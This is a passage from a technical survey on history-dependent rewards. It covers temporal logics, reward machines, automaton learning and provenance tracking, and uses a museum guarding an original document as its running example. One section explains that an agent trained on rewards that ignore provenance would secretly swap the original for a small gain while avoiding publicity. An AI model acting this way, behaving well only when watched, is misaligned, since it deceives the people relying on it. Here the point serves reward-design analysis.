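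The kind of reward affected running time more than the environment's dynamics did. A reward for the first time that $n$ conditions all hold multiplies the number of states by a constant. A reward for $n$ conditions holding in a fixed order from the start multiplies it by a factor proportional to $n$. A reward for all $n$ conditions having held $n$ steps ago multiplies it by about $2^n$. The most realistic test problem was an elevator that had to serve passengers with special requirements, such as travelling in one direction only. Only very small instances could be solved, while the best planners for the version without history-dependent rewards could handle 20 passengers and 40 floors.

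### Conditions that look forward

Thiébaux and colleagues also introduced a reward language that describes the future. It has a special symbol, written here as "pay", which means that the reward is due now. "φ until ψ" means that φ holds from now until the first step at which ψ is true, if there is one. The museum's condition becomes "pay until swap".

The agent rewrites this formula at each step, a procedure called progression. At a step without an exchange, the formula can hold only if the agent receives the reward now, so the agent receives it and "pay until swap" carries over to the next step. At a step with an exchange, the formula reduces to "true" and gives no further reward. The current formula serves as the agent's memory. The designer must choose each sheet's formula at the outset, and asserts that a sheet is the original by assigning it "pay until swap".

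The method lets the agent build labelled states as it searches, without first exploring the whole environment. Thiébaux and colleagues call the result blind minimal, meaning it has the fewest states possible without looking ahead. Suppose a sale is worth something only if a buyer appears exactly $k$ days later, and no buyer ever can. The method still labels states by when the sale took place, because ruling out a buyer would require looking ahead. The language also lets designers write rewards that make no sense, such as one due today if something happens tomorrow. The software raises an exception when a formula has become impossible to satisfy, but designers are responsible for avoiding such formulas.

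### Finite-trace logics compiled to automata

Past-tense formulas can't express some simple patterns. Thiébaux and colleagues note that these formulas define exactly the star-free regular languages, a class that excludes some patterns that require counting. For example, no such formula can specify that a run of states that all contain $p$ is rewarded if and only if the run has even length.

This limit can matter for provenance. Suppose the museum keeps the original but swaps in the replica whenever the original goes out for conservation, then swaps them back when it returns. The original is then on display exactly when the number of swaps is even. "Always ¬swap" is false forever after the first swap, and no past-tense formula in "swap" alone can express "an even number of times". If the staff record departures and returns as separate events, a formula such as "¬out since in" is enough, again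 with the right assertion at the start. Whether a formula can express the condition therefore depends on the choice of propositions as well as the logic.

Brafman and colleagues use two logics that describe finite sequences of events. LTLf has the usual future-tense operators and can express the same patterns as the past-tense logic. LDLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, introduced, adds regular expressions, a notation for patterns with sequences, choices and repetition. In LDLf, "not swapped since it was signed" is

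$$\langle \text{true}^*;\ \text{sign};\ (\neg\text{swap})^* \rangle\, \text{end},$$

which means any number of steps, then a signing, then only steps without an exchange until the end of the history so far. The semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "repeated any number of times, including zero". The even-number condition is

$$\langle \big((\neg\text{swap})^*;\ \text{swap};\ (\neg\text{swap})^*;\ \text{swap}\big)^*;\ (\neg\text{swap})^* \rangle\, \text{end}.$$

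The method compiles each reward formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one step at a time and moves to exactly one next state at each step. The machine for the "since" condition has two states, "good" and "not good". A signing moves it to "good", an exchange without a signing moves it to "not good", and any other step leaves it where it is. The agent's new state combines the original state with the current state of each machine, and the agent earns $r_i$ whenever machine $i$ reaches an accepting state, here "good". An automaton that outputs the reward itself is called a reward machine. For the document signed in 1863, the designer has to start the machine in "good".

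A formula first becomes a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states from the same state and input, and which can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase in size. Brafman and colleagues say that the size is manageable in most cases. The bound for LDLf is no worse than the bound for LTLf.

They prove that the combined process is minimal if each automaton is minimal and the accepting states of different formulas stay distinct. A designer can therefore add a condition for a new acquisition without rebuilding the rest. The combined process still separates cases in which different formulas happen to give the same total reward, which is the waste that Thiébaux and colleagues found. The proof also covers every conceivable sequence of events, so a smaller process may be possible where the environment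 makes some sequences impossible.

Brafman and colleagues also describe a variant that rewards only complete histories, which is closer to a utility $U(h)$. It adds a "stop" action and rewards the agent for the formulas that are true when it takes that action. If the agent guards the original for 29 days, swaps it on the thirtieth and then stops, it receives a total of 29 from a daily reward of 1 for "never swapped so far", but nothing from a single reward given when it stops.

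### What the compilers can handle

Writing conditions in the past tense has a computational advantage. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) shows that past-tense versions of LTLf and LDLf avoid one of the two exponentials in the size of the deterministic automaton, which is consistent with the $2^L$ bound from 1996. The designer has to write the condition in the past tense from the start, because translating between future and past tense takes a lot of computation. For planning without probabilities, *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic (Extended Abstract)* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of added variables grows at most linearly with the length of a past-tense goal. Provenance conditions are naturally about the past, so they are well suited to this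 approach.

The tools that turn LTLf formulas into automata have changed quickly. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) introduced Lisa, which could return automata that weren't minimal. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) used Lydia, which returns minimal automata, and rated it the best tool overall. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses the Spot library and describes its translation as state of the art. In its tests, 30 of the 1,145 problems, each made up of 2 to 50 formulas, exceeded the 300-second limit while the tool was still building automata for the individual formulas. These problems come from a competition in synthesis, the automatic construction of strategies that satisfy a formula, so they are weak evidence about museums. But the "never" and "since" conditions need only two states each, so compiling them is unlikely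 to be the bottleneck.

Other recent work extends the approach to histories that never end, for goals such as "the original is on display again and again, forever". The automata for such goals are harder to make deterministic. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) avoids part of the difficulty by using two languages that build these goals from conditions on finite histories. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate ordinary LTL, the standard logic for infinite histories, into one of these languages. The translation takes linear time once the formula is in a normal form, but that form can be exponentially longer than the original formula. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) translates formulas that include past-tense operators into automata.

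Since version 2.15, Spot's synthesis tool has also accepted events that the agent can't observe, as *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes. It handles them with belief states, which track every state the automaton might be in given what the agent has seen. If the cleaner's exchanges are such events and leave no visible sign, the belief state for "never swapped so far" includes both "true" and "false" after the first night. No later observation rules out either, so no strategy can guarantee that the condition holds.

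## Reward machines as memory for the objective

A designer who already knows which events matter can skip the temporal logic and write the automaton directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues recommend this in *Reward Machines* (2020) partly because it speeds up learning. An agent usually can't inspect the program that computes its reward, so it only finds out the reward for what it has just done. With a reward machine, it can inspect the program and work out what it would have earned if the past had been different.

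### A machine for the museum

A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of states, a start state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states in which the task ends, a transition function $\delta_u$ and a reward function $\delta_r$. The designer also chooses a finite set $P$ of events. A labelling function $L$ looks at each step of the environment and returns the events that occurred in it:

$$L: S \times A \times S \to 2^P, \qquad \delta_u: U \times 2^P \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r: U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R},$$

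where $2^P$ is the set of all subsets of $P$. Suppose action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$ while the machine is in state $u$. With $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$, the machine moves to $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ and the agent receives $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so the reward can also include things like the energy an action uses.

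The museum's "swap" action both put the replica in the case and destroyed the original. Here we split it into two events. In an "exchange", the sheet in the case and the sheet in the storeroom trade places, and in a "burn", somebody burns the sheet in the storeroom. At most one of these happens per step, and the museum can print another replica whenever it needs one. The machine needs three states, which record whether the original is in the case, in the store or lost. It starts in "case" and has no terminal states. Each entry in the table gives the next state and the reward.

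| Machine state | exchange | burn | neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| case | store, 0 | case, 1 | case, 1 |
| store | case, 1 | lost, 0 | store, 0 |
| lost | lost, 0 | lost, 0 | lost, 0 |

Burning the stored sheet is harmless if it is a replica and a disaster if it is the original. The sensors return the same readings either way, but the labelling function can report the agent's own exchanges because it takes the action as input as well as the states. It would need another source of information to report an exchange made by a cleaner. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that event detectors work perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic for many real problems. The museum examples rely on the same assumption. As with temporal formulas, starting in "case" assumes that the sheet was the original when the agent took over.

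### The product with the environment

The reward depends on history if the state is only $s$, but not if the state is the pair $(s, u)$. The combined process has the transition probabilities

$$p'\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

for every non-terminal $u$. Once $s$, $u$, $a$ and $s'$ are fixed, $L$ determines the events, and the events together with $u$ determine the reward. Nothing earlier enters the calculation, so the reward is Markovian and, as with the labelled states of Bacchus and colleagues, policies keep their value.

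In the museum example, the merged state $m$ becomes three states: $(m, \text{case})$, $(m, \text{store})$ and $(m, \text{lost})$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best return from $(m, \text{case})$ is 100. The best return from $(m, \text{store})$ is also 100, because the agent can exchange the sheets back for a return of $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. From $(m, \text{lost})$ the best return is 0. If the agent is offered a one-off reward of 0.01 for burning whatever is in the storeroom, it accepts in $(m, \text{case})$, where the stored sheet is a replica, but refuses in $(m, \text{store})$, where it would burn the original and lose the return of 100.

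### Learning with a known machine

Any reinforcement learning method can run on the pairs. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from each action in each pair. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a')$. Used this way, it treats $(m, \text{case})$ and $(m, \text{store})$ as unrelated states, so it has to learn about each separately.

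Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), lets an agent learn more from each step. After observing $s$, $a$ and $s'$, the agent goes through every machine state $\bar u$ and computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from it. It then learns from all of these experiences, not only the real one. Suppose the museum agent burns a replica while the original hangs in the case, and earns 1. In the machine state "store", the same act would have earned 0 and led to "lost". The agent therefore learns the consequences of burning the original without ever having done it.

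These computed experiences are correct only if the environment would have responded the same way whatever the machine's state. That holds in the museum, where all readings are the same. If a swap could set off a humidity alarm, $s'$ might have been different after a swap, and the environment's state would have to include the cause of the alarm. If the condition holds and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy.

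Reward shaping uses the machine to reward the agent for intermediate progress. The designer picks a number $\Phi(u)$ for each machine state and adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. An older theorem guarantees that this doesn't change which policies are optimal. Toro Icarte and colleagues set $\Phi(u) = -v^*(u)$, where $v^*(u)$ is the best return from $u$ if the agent could trigger any event. In one of their tasks, a robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping adds 0.09 for each step before the robot has the coffee and 0.1 for each step afterwards. But it also adds 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, because that ends the task, a flaw that Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge.

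The flaw is bigger in the museum. There $v^*$ is 100 in "case" and "store" and 0 in "lost", so burning the original earns an immediate bonus of 100, while not burning it earns 1 per step forever. These bonuses have the same discounted total, so the best policy still protects the original. But early in training, an agent receives the 100 long before it can estimate the value of later rewards. Setting $\Phi(u) = +v^*(u)$ instead would give an immediate penalty of 100 for burning the original, which seems better when the task is to guard something.

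The machine can also divide a task into parts. In the hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses which transition to aim for. The agent learns quickly but can settle on a poor solution, because each lower-level policy completes its own transition as fast as possible, regardless of the rest of the task. For example, the coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

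Their experiments show both effects. In a small grid office with four tasks, they ran each method 60 times. CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. The hierarchical method improved fastest at first but levelled off below the optimum. In a larger grid with ten crafting tasks, plain Q-learning performed very poorly.

They also trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with the hierarchical method, which made it run at full speed into each turn and overshoot. The underlying learning algorithm on its own was still no better than random after 30 million training steps. But on a one-way course with a reward only at the finish, the robot reached the end in under 90 steps with the hierarchical method, while with CRM it finished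 in 120 steps in only some runs.

The extra learning takes computing time. On the ten crafting tasks together, the average run took 1.3 minutes for plain Q-learning, 49 for CRM and 62 for the hierarchical method. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones.

More recent work adds guarantees on how much experience an agent needs. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, start from R-Max, an older algorithm that estimates the environment's transition probabilities and assumes the best about anything it hasn't sampled often enough. Run on pairs, R-Max has to sample each action separately in every pair. Their algorithm, QR-Max, uses the factorisation

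$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(u' \mid s', u)$$

and estimates the two factors separately, so what it learns about the environment in one machine state carries over to all the others. In their experiments, an environment transition counts as known after 39 samples and a machine transition after one. With 100 environment states, 5 actions and 10 machine states, R-Max would need up to $100 \times 10 \times 5 \times 39 = 195{,}000$ samples at the same threshold, and QR-Max up to $100 \times 5 \times 39 + 100 \times 10 = 20{,}500$. They prove that, with high probability, QR-Max is noticeably worse than optimal on only a polynomial number of steps.

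The table gives the average number of training steps, over ten runs, that each algorithm needed to match the best policy. QRM is an earlier form of CRM and is identical to it in small discrete worlds. QR-MaxRM is QR-Max with the machine supplied in advance, so it can use counterfactual experiences too.

| Map | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
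| Office, 12 × 9 | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze, 15 × 15 | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The maze has two coffee machines, a nearby one worth 1 and a more distant one worth 1,000, and QRM kept using the nearby one for millions of steps. Trapasso and colleagues describe their approach as one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than its rivals. However, QR-Max has a tenfold advantage over R-Max only in the office map. In the other two maps, it needs about a quarter as many steps as R-Max.

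### What a finite machine cannot tell apart

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if and only if a finite set of regular expressions over the steps $(s, a, s')$ is enough to sort histories into the classes that the reward distinguishes.

Automata theory has an equivalent test. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. A finite machine exists exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. The museum's document has three classes, one for each place the original can be.

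A reward machine cannot represent a reward that requires counting without an upper limit. Suppose the museum also lends out copies of the document and should earn 1 on every day when no copy is out. For any machine with $k$ states, consider the $k + 1$ histories in which the museum has lent 0, 1, 2, …, $k$ copies and none has come back. At least two of these histories, with $i$ and $j$ copies out and $i < j$, leave the machine in the same state. If $i$ copies then come back and a day passes with no new loans, the first history should earn 1 on that day and the second 0, but the machine gives both the same reward.

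In practice, this limit mostly means that the machine has to be larger. A museum that owns 100 copies can never have more than 100 out, so a machine with 101 states can keep the count. The number of pairs of environment and machine states is then 101 times the number of environment states, which makes learning harder but not impossible. Tracking a single document often takes far less memory, such as the one bit for a "since" condition.

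### Counters, stacks and richer events

Toro Icarte and colleagues leave machines with external memory to future work and suggest looking at more powerful grammars. The simplest such memory is a counter that events can raise or lower and that the machine can compare with zero. One counter and one machine state are enough for the loans, however many copies exist. But the number of pairs becomes infinite, so the agent can't keep a table with an entry for each, the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning no longer applies, and the agent has to generalise from three copies to three hundred. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether two such machines always give the same rewards. A designer who simplifies an objective may therefore be unable to check that the new version gives the same rewards as the original.

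A pushdown machine has a stack, a list on which it can only add, read or remove the top item. This suits loans within loans. If the museum lends the document to a university and the university lends it to a gallery, the stack holds both names, and each return removes the top one. A counter would record that the document is two loans away but not who has it. A finite machine can do the same as the stack up to a fixed depth, but with ten possible borrowers and at most three loans in a chain it needs $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$ states. The stack is a poor store of provenance, however, because once the gallery returns the document, the stack no longer shows that the gallery ever had it.

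Other extensions keep the machine finite and change how it reads events. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that ordinary reward machines need a hand-written labelling function for every environment and task. The transitions in their machines carry formulas, such as "humidity is above 60", that are evaluated directly on the environment's state. In their experiments, these machines give the same results as ordinary reward machines without labels. The designer must ensure that exactly one transition applies to each possible reading, and the formulas must belong to a logic in which a computer can check this.

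Leaving out the labelling function removes something the museum needs. Krug and Neider's formulas depend only on the state the agent arrives in, so in the merged model they can't detect an exchange, just as histories without actions couldn't. The machines that Trapasso and colleagues use have the same restriction. Adding the agent's last action to the state would again remove this restriction, but that amounts to writing part of the labelling function by hand.

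Zhou and Li earlier proposed a different machine, also called a "symbolic reward machine", whose formulas and rewards can depend on the entire history. Such a machine could count loans without limit. Krug and Neider reply that if the reward function can read the whole history, the machine is unnecessary in principle. The user also has to design the machine's structure, because Zhou and Li's algorithm only fills in missing values.

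In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) define events with formulas about measurements over an interval, such as "humidity stayed below 60% for the last 24 hours". Each formula also has a margin, called its robustness. If the day's highest reading was 57%, the margin is 3 points, and the agent can use it to notice that humidity is nearing the limit before a breach. The reward machine stays small because it doesn't have to count the hours, but something else has to store the day's readings. If the agent's state includes neither those readings nor the margin, the reward may no longer be Markovian on the pairs of environment state and machine state. Partly for this reason, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues prefer to define events with formulas that cover short periods.

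Stochastic reward machines, from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, output a probability distribution over rewards, and the agent receives a random draw from it. If the agent already has the machine, the randomness makes little difference, since two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies. Learning the machine is harder, because the same history can earn different rewards on different occasions. An ordinary learning method will either find no machine that fits or build a huge one that fits the noise.

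### Learning the machine from rewards

When nobody has written the machine, an agent can try to infer it from traces, which are records of events and the rewards that followed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* combines standard reinforcement learning with two older methods for learning automata. One is Dana Angluin's algorithm L\*, in which a learner puts two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks what reward follows a particular sequence of events. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine and asks for a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine predicts the wrong reward.

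Here is how L\* would learn the museum's machine if the reward is 1 whenever the original is in the case:

1. The learner asks about the situation before any event and about each single event. Only "exchange" leads to a reward of 0, so the learner adds a second state for what follows an exchange.
2. It asks what happens if each event follows an exchange. Another exchange restores the reward, while "burn" and "neither" leave it at 0. The learner concludes that burning the stored sheet changes nothing, and proposes a machine with two states.
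3. The teacher replies with a counterexample: exchange, burn, exchange. The proposed machine predicts a reward of 1, but the original is gone and the reward is 0.
4. The learner now uses "and then exchange" as an additional test. This test separates "store" from "lost", and gives the learner the third state.

The second method, state merging, uses the traces the agent already has. It arranges them in a tree with a branch for each history, then merges branches that don't conflict, starting with the merges that have the most evidence. An early wrong merge can lead to more wrong merges later. For example, if no trace includes an exchange after the original burned, the method can merge "store" with "lost".

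Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can guarantee even an approximately correct one. Guarantees therefore require a teacher, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* uses the environment as one. The paper proves that the L\* version converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided that the underlying learner also converges to an optimal policy and keeps trying every action.

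Its experiments show that results depend heavily on whether the agent can reproduce a sequence on demand. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between several levers and earned a reward for pulling the first one four times in a row and then the third. Ordinary learners earned nothing because they settled on a single lever. L\* did much better than state merging because the agent could try any sequence. In the other test, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time, so a given sequence of ten moves would succeed on about 0.6% of attempts. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program recorded the answer as "no reward", which could be false.

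On the grid, state merging did better than L\* when the robot earned a delayed reward for picking up fruit after cleaning every stain. Combined with Q-learning, state merging reached the optimal policy after about 3 million steps, while L\* performed poorly. L\* did better when the reward was for picking up fruit immediately after two moves to the right. It needed about 10 million steps, compared with 6 million for a learner given the correct automaton from the start. With two history-dependent rewards at once, none of the automaton-learning combinations found the best policy.

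*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) makes L\* more practical by assuming that the agent knows the environment's transition probabilities and only has to learn the rewards. For each membership query, the agent can then compute the strategy that produces the required sequence in the fewest expected steps. On three small problems, the agent needed an average of 835, 6,060 and 850 membership queries and learned a correct machine each time.

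They also prove that the agent eventually reaches an average reward set by a human expert, provided that reward is achievable. While the learned machine predicts a lower average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Once the prediction is high enough, the agent follows the best policy for the machine and revises the machine only if a reward contradicts it, so mistakes about situations that this policy never reaches can remain.

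An agent in a museum could hardly learn this way, because somebody would have to burn the original to find the counterexample in step 3. The method of Rens and colleagues also relies on an action that returns the environment to its starting state, and no action brings back a burned document. They note that resetting isn't always feasible and leave safe learning as an open challenge. The agent could practise in a simulation instead, but whoever programmed the simulated rewards would already need to know the difference between "store" and "lost".

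QR-Max avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need to know the machine's transition function in advance. But it needs to observe the machine's current state after every step, so somebody must already have built the machine and be running it. Trapasso and colleagues leave the case of an unknown machine with an unobserved state to future work.

When rewards are noisy, the method for learning stochastic reward machines further requires a known limit on the noise. It also requires that no two reward distributions with different averages fit inside a single interval of the width this limit allows. Suppose the museum's reward varies between 0.8 and 1.2 with the original and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the replica. The allowed width is 0.4, and no interval of that width covers both ranges, so the learner can separate the two cases. If the ranges are instead 0.8 to 1 and 0 to 1, the allowed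 width is 1 and both fit inside one interval, so the learner may treat the original and the replica as the same even though their average rewards differ.

### When the training rewards ignore provenance

All these methods need rewards that differ after different histories. Suppose the museum trains its agent on ticket sales, which are the same whether the case holds the original or a perfect replica. The labelling function still labels every exchange and every burning correctly. L\* queries the starting situation and each of the three single events. All four queries return the same answer, so L\* proposes a machine with one state. No counterexample exists, so the learning ends. The agent will then swap for any small gain, as it did in the merged model.

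More exploration wouldn't help. Rens and colleagues prove that random play finds a counterexample if and only if the learned machine and the true one give different rewards after some sequence of events. L\* always returns the smallest machine that fits. In one of their test problems, it merged two pairs of states that the experimenters had written separately, because the states in each pair always led to the same rewards. Krug and Neider's learner starts from a single state and looks for a new machine only when a reward contradicts the current one, so it would stay at one state too. The smallest reward machine merges histories that imply the same future rewards, much as a predictive state does for observations. If neither the observations nor the rewards reflect provenance, adding the machine to the model doesn't recover it.

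A reward signal that only sometimes reflects provenance can be more misleading. Suppose ticket sales collapse once a newspaper reports a swap, and the agent's labels include "report". The smallest machine has two states, moves from one to the other when a report appears, and ignores "exchange" and "burn". An agent that maximises this reward will avoid publicity, but it has no reason to avoid swapping the document if it can do so without anyone finding out.

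A person can supply the missing distinction by answering the learner's questions in place of the environment. For example, a curator can say that "exchange, burn, exchange" leaves the museum without its original, so the sequence doesn't have to be tried. The number of questions L\* needs grows only polynomially with the number of events, the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention a related option, in which people say which of two trajectories they prefer, and suggest combining this feedback with a machine whose structure the user has drawn.

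A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if their sequences of event labels differ. Suppose a restorer repaints half of one document and only dusts another, and the labels record both as "neither". The curator would value the two documents differently, but the learner sees the same sequence of labels for both and gets two conflicting answers. No machine that reads only those labels can fit both answers, however much memory it has, until someone adds an event for repainting.

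## Provenance variables attached to objects

The reward machine for the signed document tracks a single sheet. For a whole collection, a designer can give each object its own record of provenance variables, which change by fixed rules as things happen to the object. The reward then depends on the records of the relevant objects. If the museum later decides to value everything a certain person once owned, it doesn't need a new machine, provided the records already list owners.

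### A rule for updating records

Let $\rho_i$ be the record of object $i$. It has four fields: who made the object, who has held it, which object it copies (if any), and whether anyone has repaired it. Let $I(e)$ be the objects whose records event $e$ changes. The update rule is

$$\rho_i' = \begin{cases} f_e(\rho_i) & \text{if } i \in I(e), \\ \rho_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with one function $f_e$ for each kind of event:

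- create($i$, $a$): the record of $i$ becomes (maker $a$, holders {$a$}, copies nothing, not repaired).
- transfer($i$, $b$): $b$ joins the holders of $i$.
- repair($i$, $c$): $c$ joins the holders of $i$, and the last field becomes "repaired".
- copy($i$, $j$, $c$): the new object $j$ gets the record (maker $c$, holders {$c$}, copies $i$, not repaired), and the record of $i$ stays the same.

Suppose Ada writes and signs sheet A, Ben writes letter B, and Ada gives A to Ben. Cleo then makes C, a perfect copy of A, from photographs. Finally Dan repairs A. A dash means that the object doesn't exist yet.

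| Event | Record of A | Record of B | Record of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| create(A, Ada) | Ada; {Ada}; copies nothing; no | – | – |
| create(B, Ben) | same | Ben; {Ben}; copies nothing; no | – |
| transfer(A, Ben) | Ada; {Ada, Ben}; copies nothing; no | same | – |
| copy(A, C, Cleo) | same | same | Cleo; {Cleo}; copies A; no |
| repair(A, Dan) | Ada; {Ada, Ben, Dan}; copies nothing; yes | same | same |

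Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the sheet in the case has Ada as its maker and is not a copy. If someone swaps A and C, each sheet keeps its record, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.

The rule for copying contains a judgement about value. Copying a computer file often duplicates its metadata. If the museum did the same, C would get A's record and the two sheets would become equivalent again. The rule for repairs uses a single yes-or-no field, so it treats a new hinge and a repainted half alike. Objects that divide or lose their identity need further rules.

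All this assumes the agent knows which sheet is A. Since A and C look the same, it has to keep track of where each one is.

### Counting the states

If each of $n$ objects has $k$ binary tags, there are up to $2^{kn}$ joint states. With four tags each, three objects have up to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ joint states, and a hundred objects have up to $2^{400}$, about $10^{120}$. The true number is lower if the rules make some combinations impossible. A list of holders needs one binary tag for each person who might be on it.

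A factored model avoids listing these states, much as the variables that Bacchus and colleagues added did for temporal formulas. For each tag, it stores only the few variables that affect the tag's next value. If that value depends only on the event and the tag's current value, the model needs 400 two-row tables for each kind of event, whereas an unfactored model would need one table with $2^{400}$ rows. The collection's current state takes 400 bits to store, and most events change only one object's tags.

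Choosing actions can still be hard. If the reward is a sum over objects, the agent can often plan for each object separately. But if there is a fire and the agent can save only one object, it has to consider them all together.

### Systems that already track origins

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives a precise method for tracing the answer to a database query back to the rows it came from. The method gives each row a tag and combines the tags as the query combines the rows. Multiplying tags records that the query used the rows together, and adding them records that it reached the same answer in different ways. A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the usual rules of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction.

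In their example, a table has three rows: $(a, b, c)$ with tag $p$, $(d, b, e)$ with tag $r$, and $(f, g, e)$ with tag $s$. A query looks for pairs of rows that share a middle value, then for pairs that share a last value. For each pair it returns the first value of one row and the last value of the other, and a row may pair with itself. The answer $(d, e)$ comes up three times: row $r$ pairs with itself in both searches, and it pairs with row $s$ in the second. The provenance of $(d, e)$ is therefore

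$$r \cdot r + r \cdot r + r \cdot s = 2r^2 + rs.$$

If the table contains row $r$ five times and row $s$ once, the answer appears $2 \times 25 + 5 = 55$ times.

An older method, why-provenance, records only which rows contributed. It gives the set $\{r, s\}$ both for $(d, e)$ and for another answer, $(f, e)$, whose polynomial is $2s^2 + rs$. Suppose row $r$ comes from an expert whom the museum no longer trusts. Without running the query again, the museum can set $r = 0$, which reduces the first polynomial to zero and the second to $2s^2$, so only $(f, e)$ still has support. The museum can also compute probabilities, but it must then replace the tags with events instead of numbers. The polynomial for $(d, e)$ becomes "$r$, or both $r$ and $s$", which is the same as $r$, so if $r$ has probability 0.5, $(d, e)$ does too.

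The polynomial shows exactly how an answer follows from the entries, but not whether the entries are true. The method of Green and colleagues also covers only positive queries, which cannot test for the absence of a row, as the claim "Nobody has exchanged this sheet" would require.

W3C's data model provides a general vocabulary for such records. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, an activity uses or generates entities over a period of time, and an agent is responsible for what happened. In the museum, sheet C is an entity, Cleo's copying is the activity that generated it, and Cleo is the agent. Different institutions can use the vocabulary to exchange records, but using it does not verify anything about them.

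It also leaves open when one entity counts as derived from another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but people wouldn't normally say that the painting derives from it. W3C also counts moving a work of art from London to New York as a derivation, and its definition covers making a new thing based on an existing one. The same relation therefore links an original to itself after the move and a replica to the original it copies. A museum that records derivations has to record the activity as well to tell these two cases apart.

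The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials, which attach a cryptographically signed "manifest" to a digital file. A manifest contains statements about what people did to the file, a claim that links these statements to a signer, the signature itself, and a hard binding to the file (C2PA, 2025). The binding is typically a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A successful check means that the manifest is intact, belongs to the file, and comes from a signer on a trusted list. It doesn't establish that the statements are true, and C2PA acknowledges that people may alter a file without updating its provenance.

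Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, show how easily a valid signature can mislead. They generated 500 images with AI, put an invisible watermark in each, and signed them with manifests that listed only editing and omitted the field that discloses AI generation, which the standard permits. The signatures were valid even though the watermarks identified the images as synthetic. A procedure that compared the two signals classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Comparing two independent records can therefore expose a misleading statement in one of them, as long as nobody has removed the other.

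Sometimes the signing device is at fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon said it would revoke the certificates, but common checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the C2PA specifications don't achieve even the two security goals they claim, which concern tampering with the credentials and with the protected parts of the file. Museums need records that last for centuries, but the researchers found an image from a pilot scheme in Arizona that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. C2PA's remedy for expiring certificates is to add a trusted timestamp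 beforehand, but they report that an attacker can replace timestamps without detection.

Even a flawless version of the standard wouldn't distinguish an original file from an exact copy, because both have the same contents and manifest and so pass the same checks. That is sensible for photographs, where nobody minds which copy they have. A signed photograph of Ada's sheet would be good evidence about the photograph, but it would match C as well as A.

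### Histories that began before the agent

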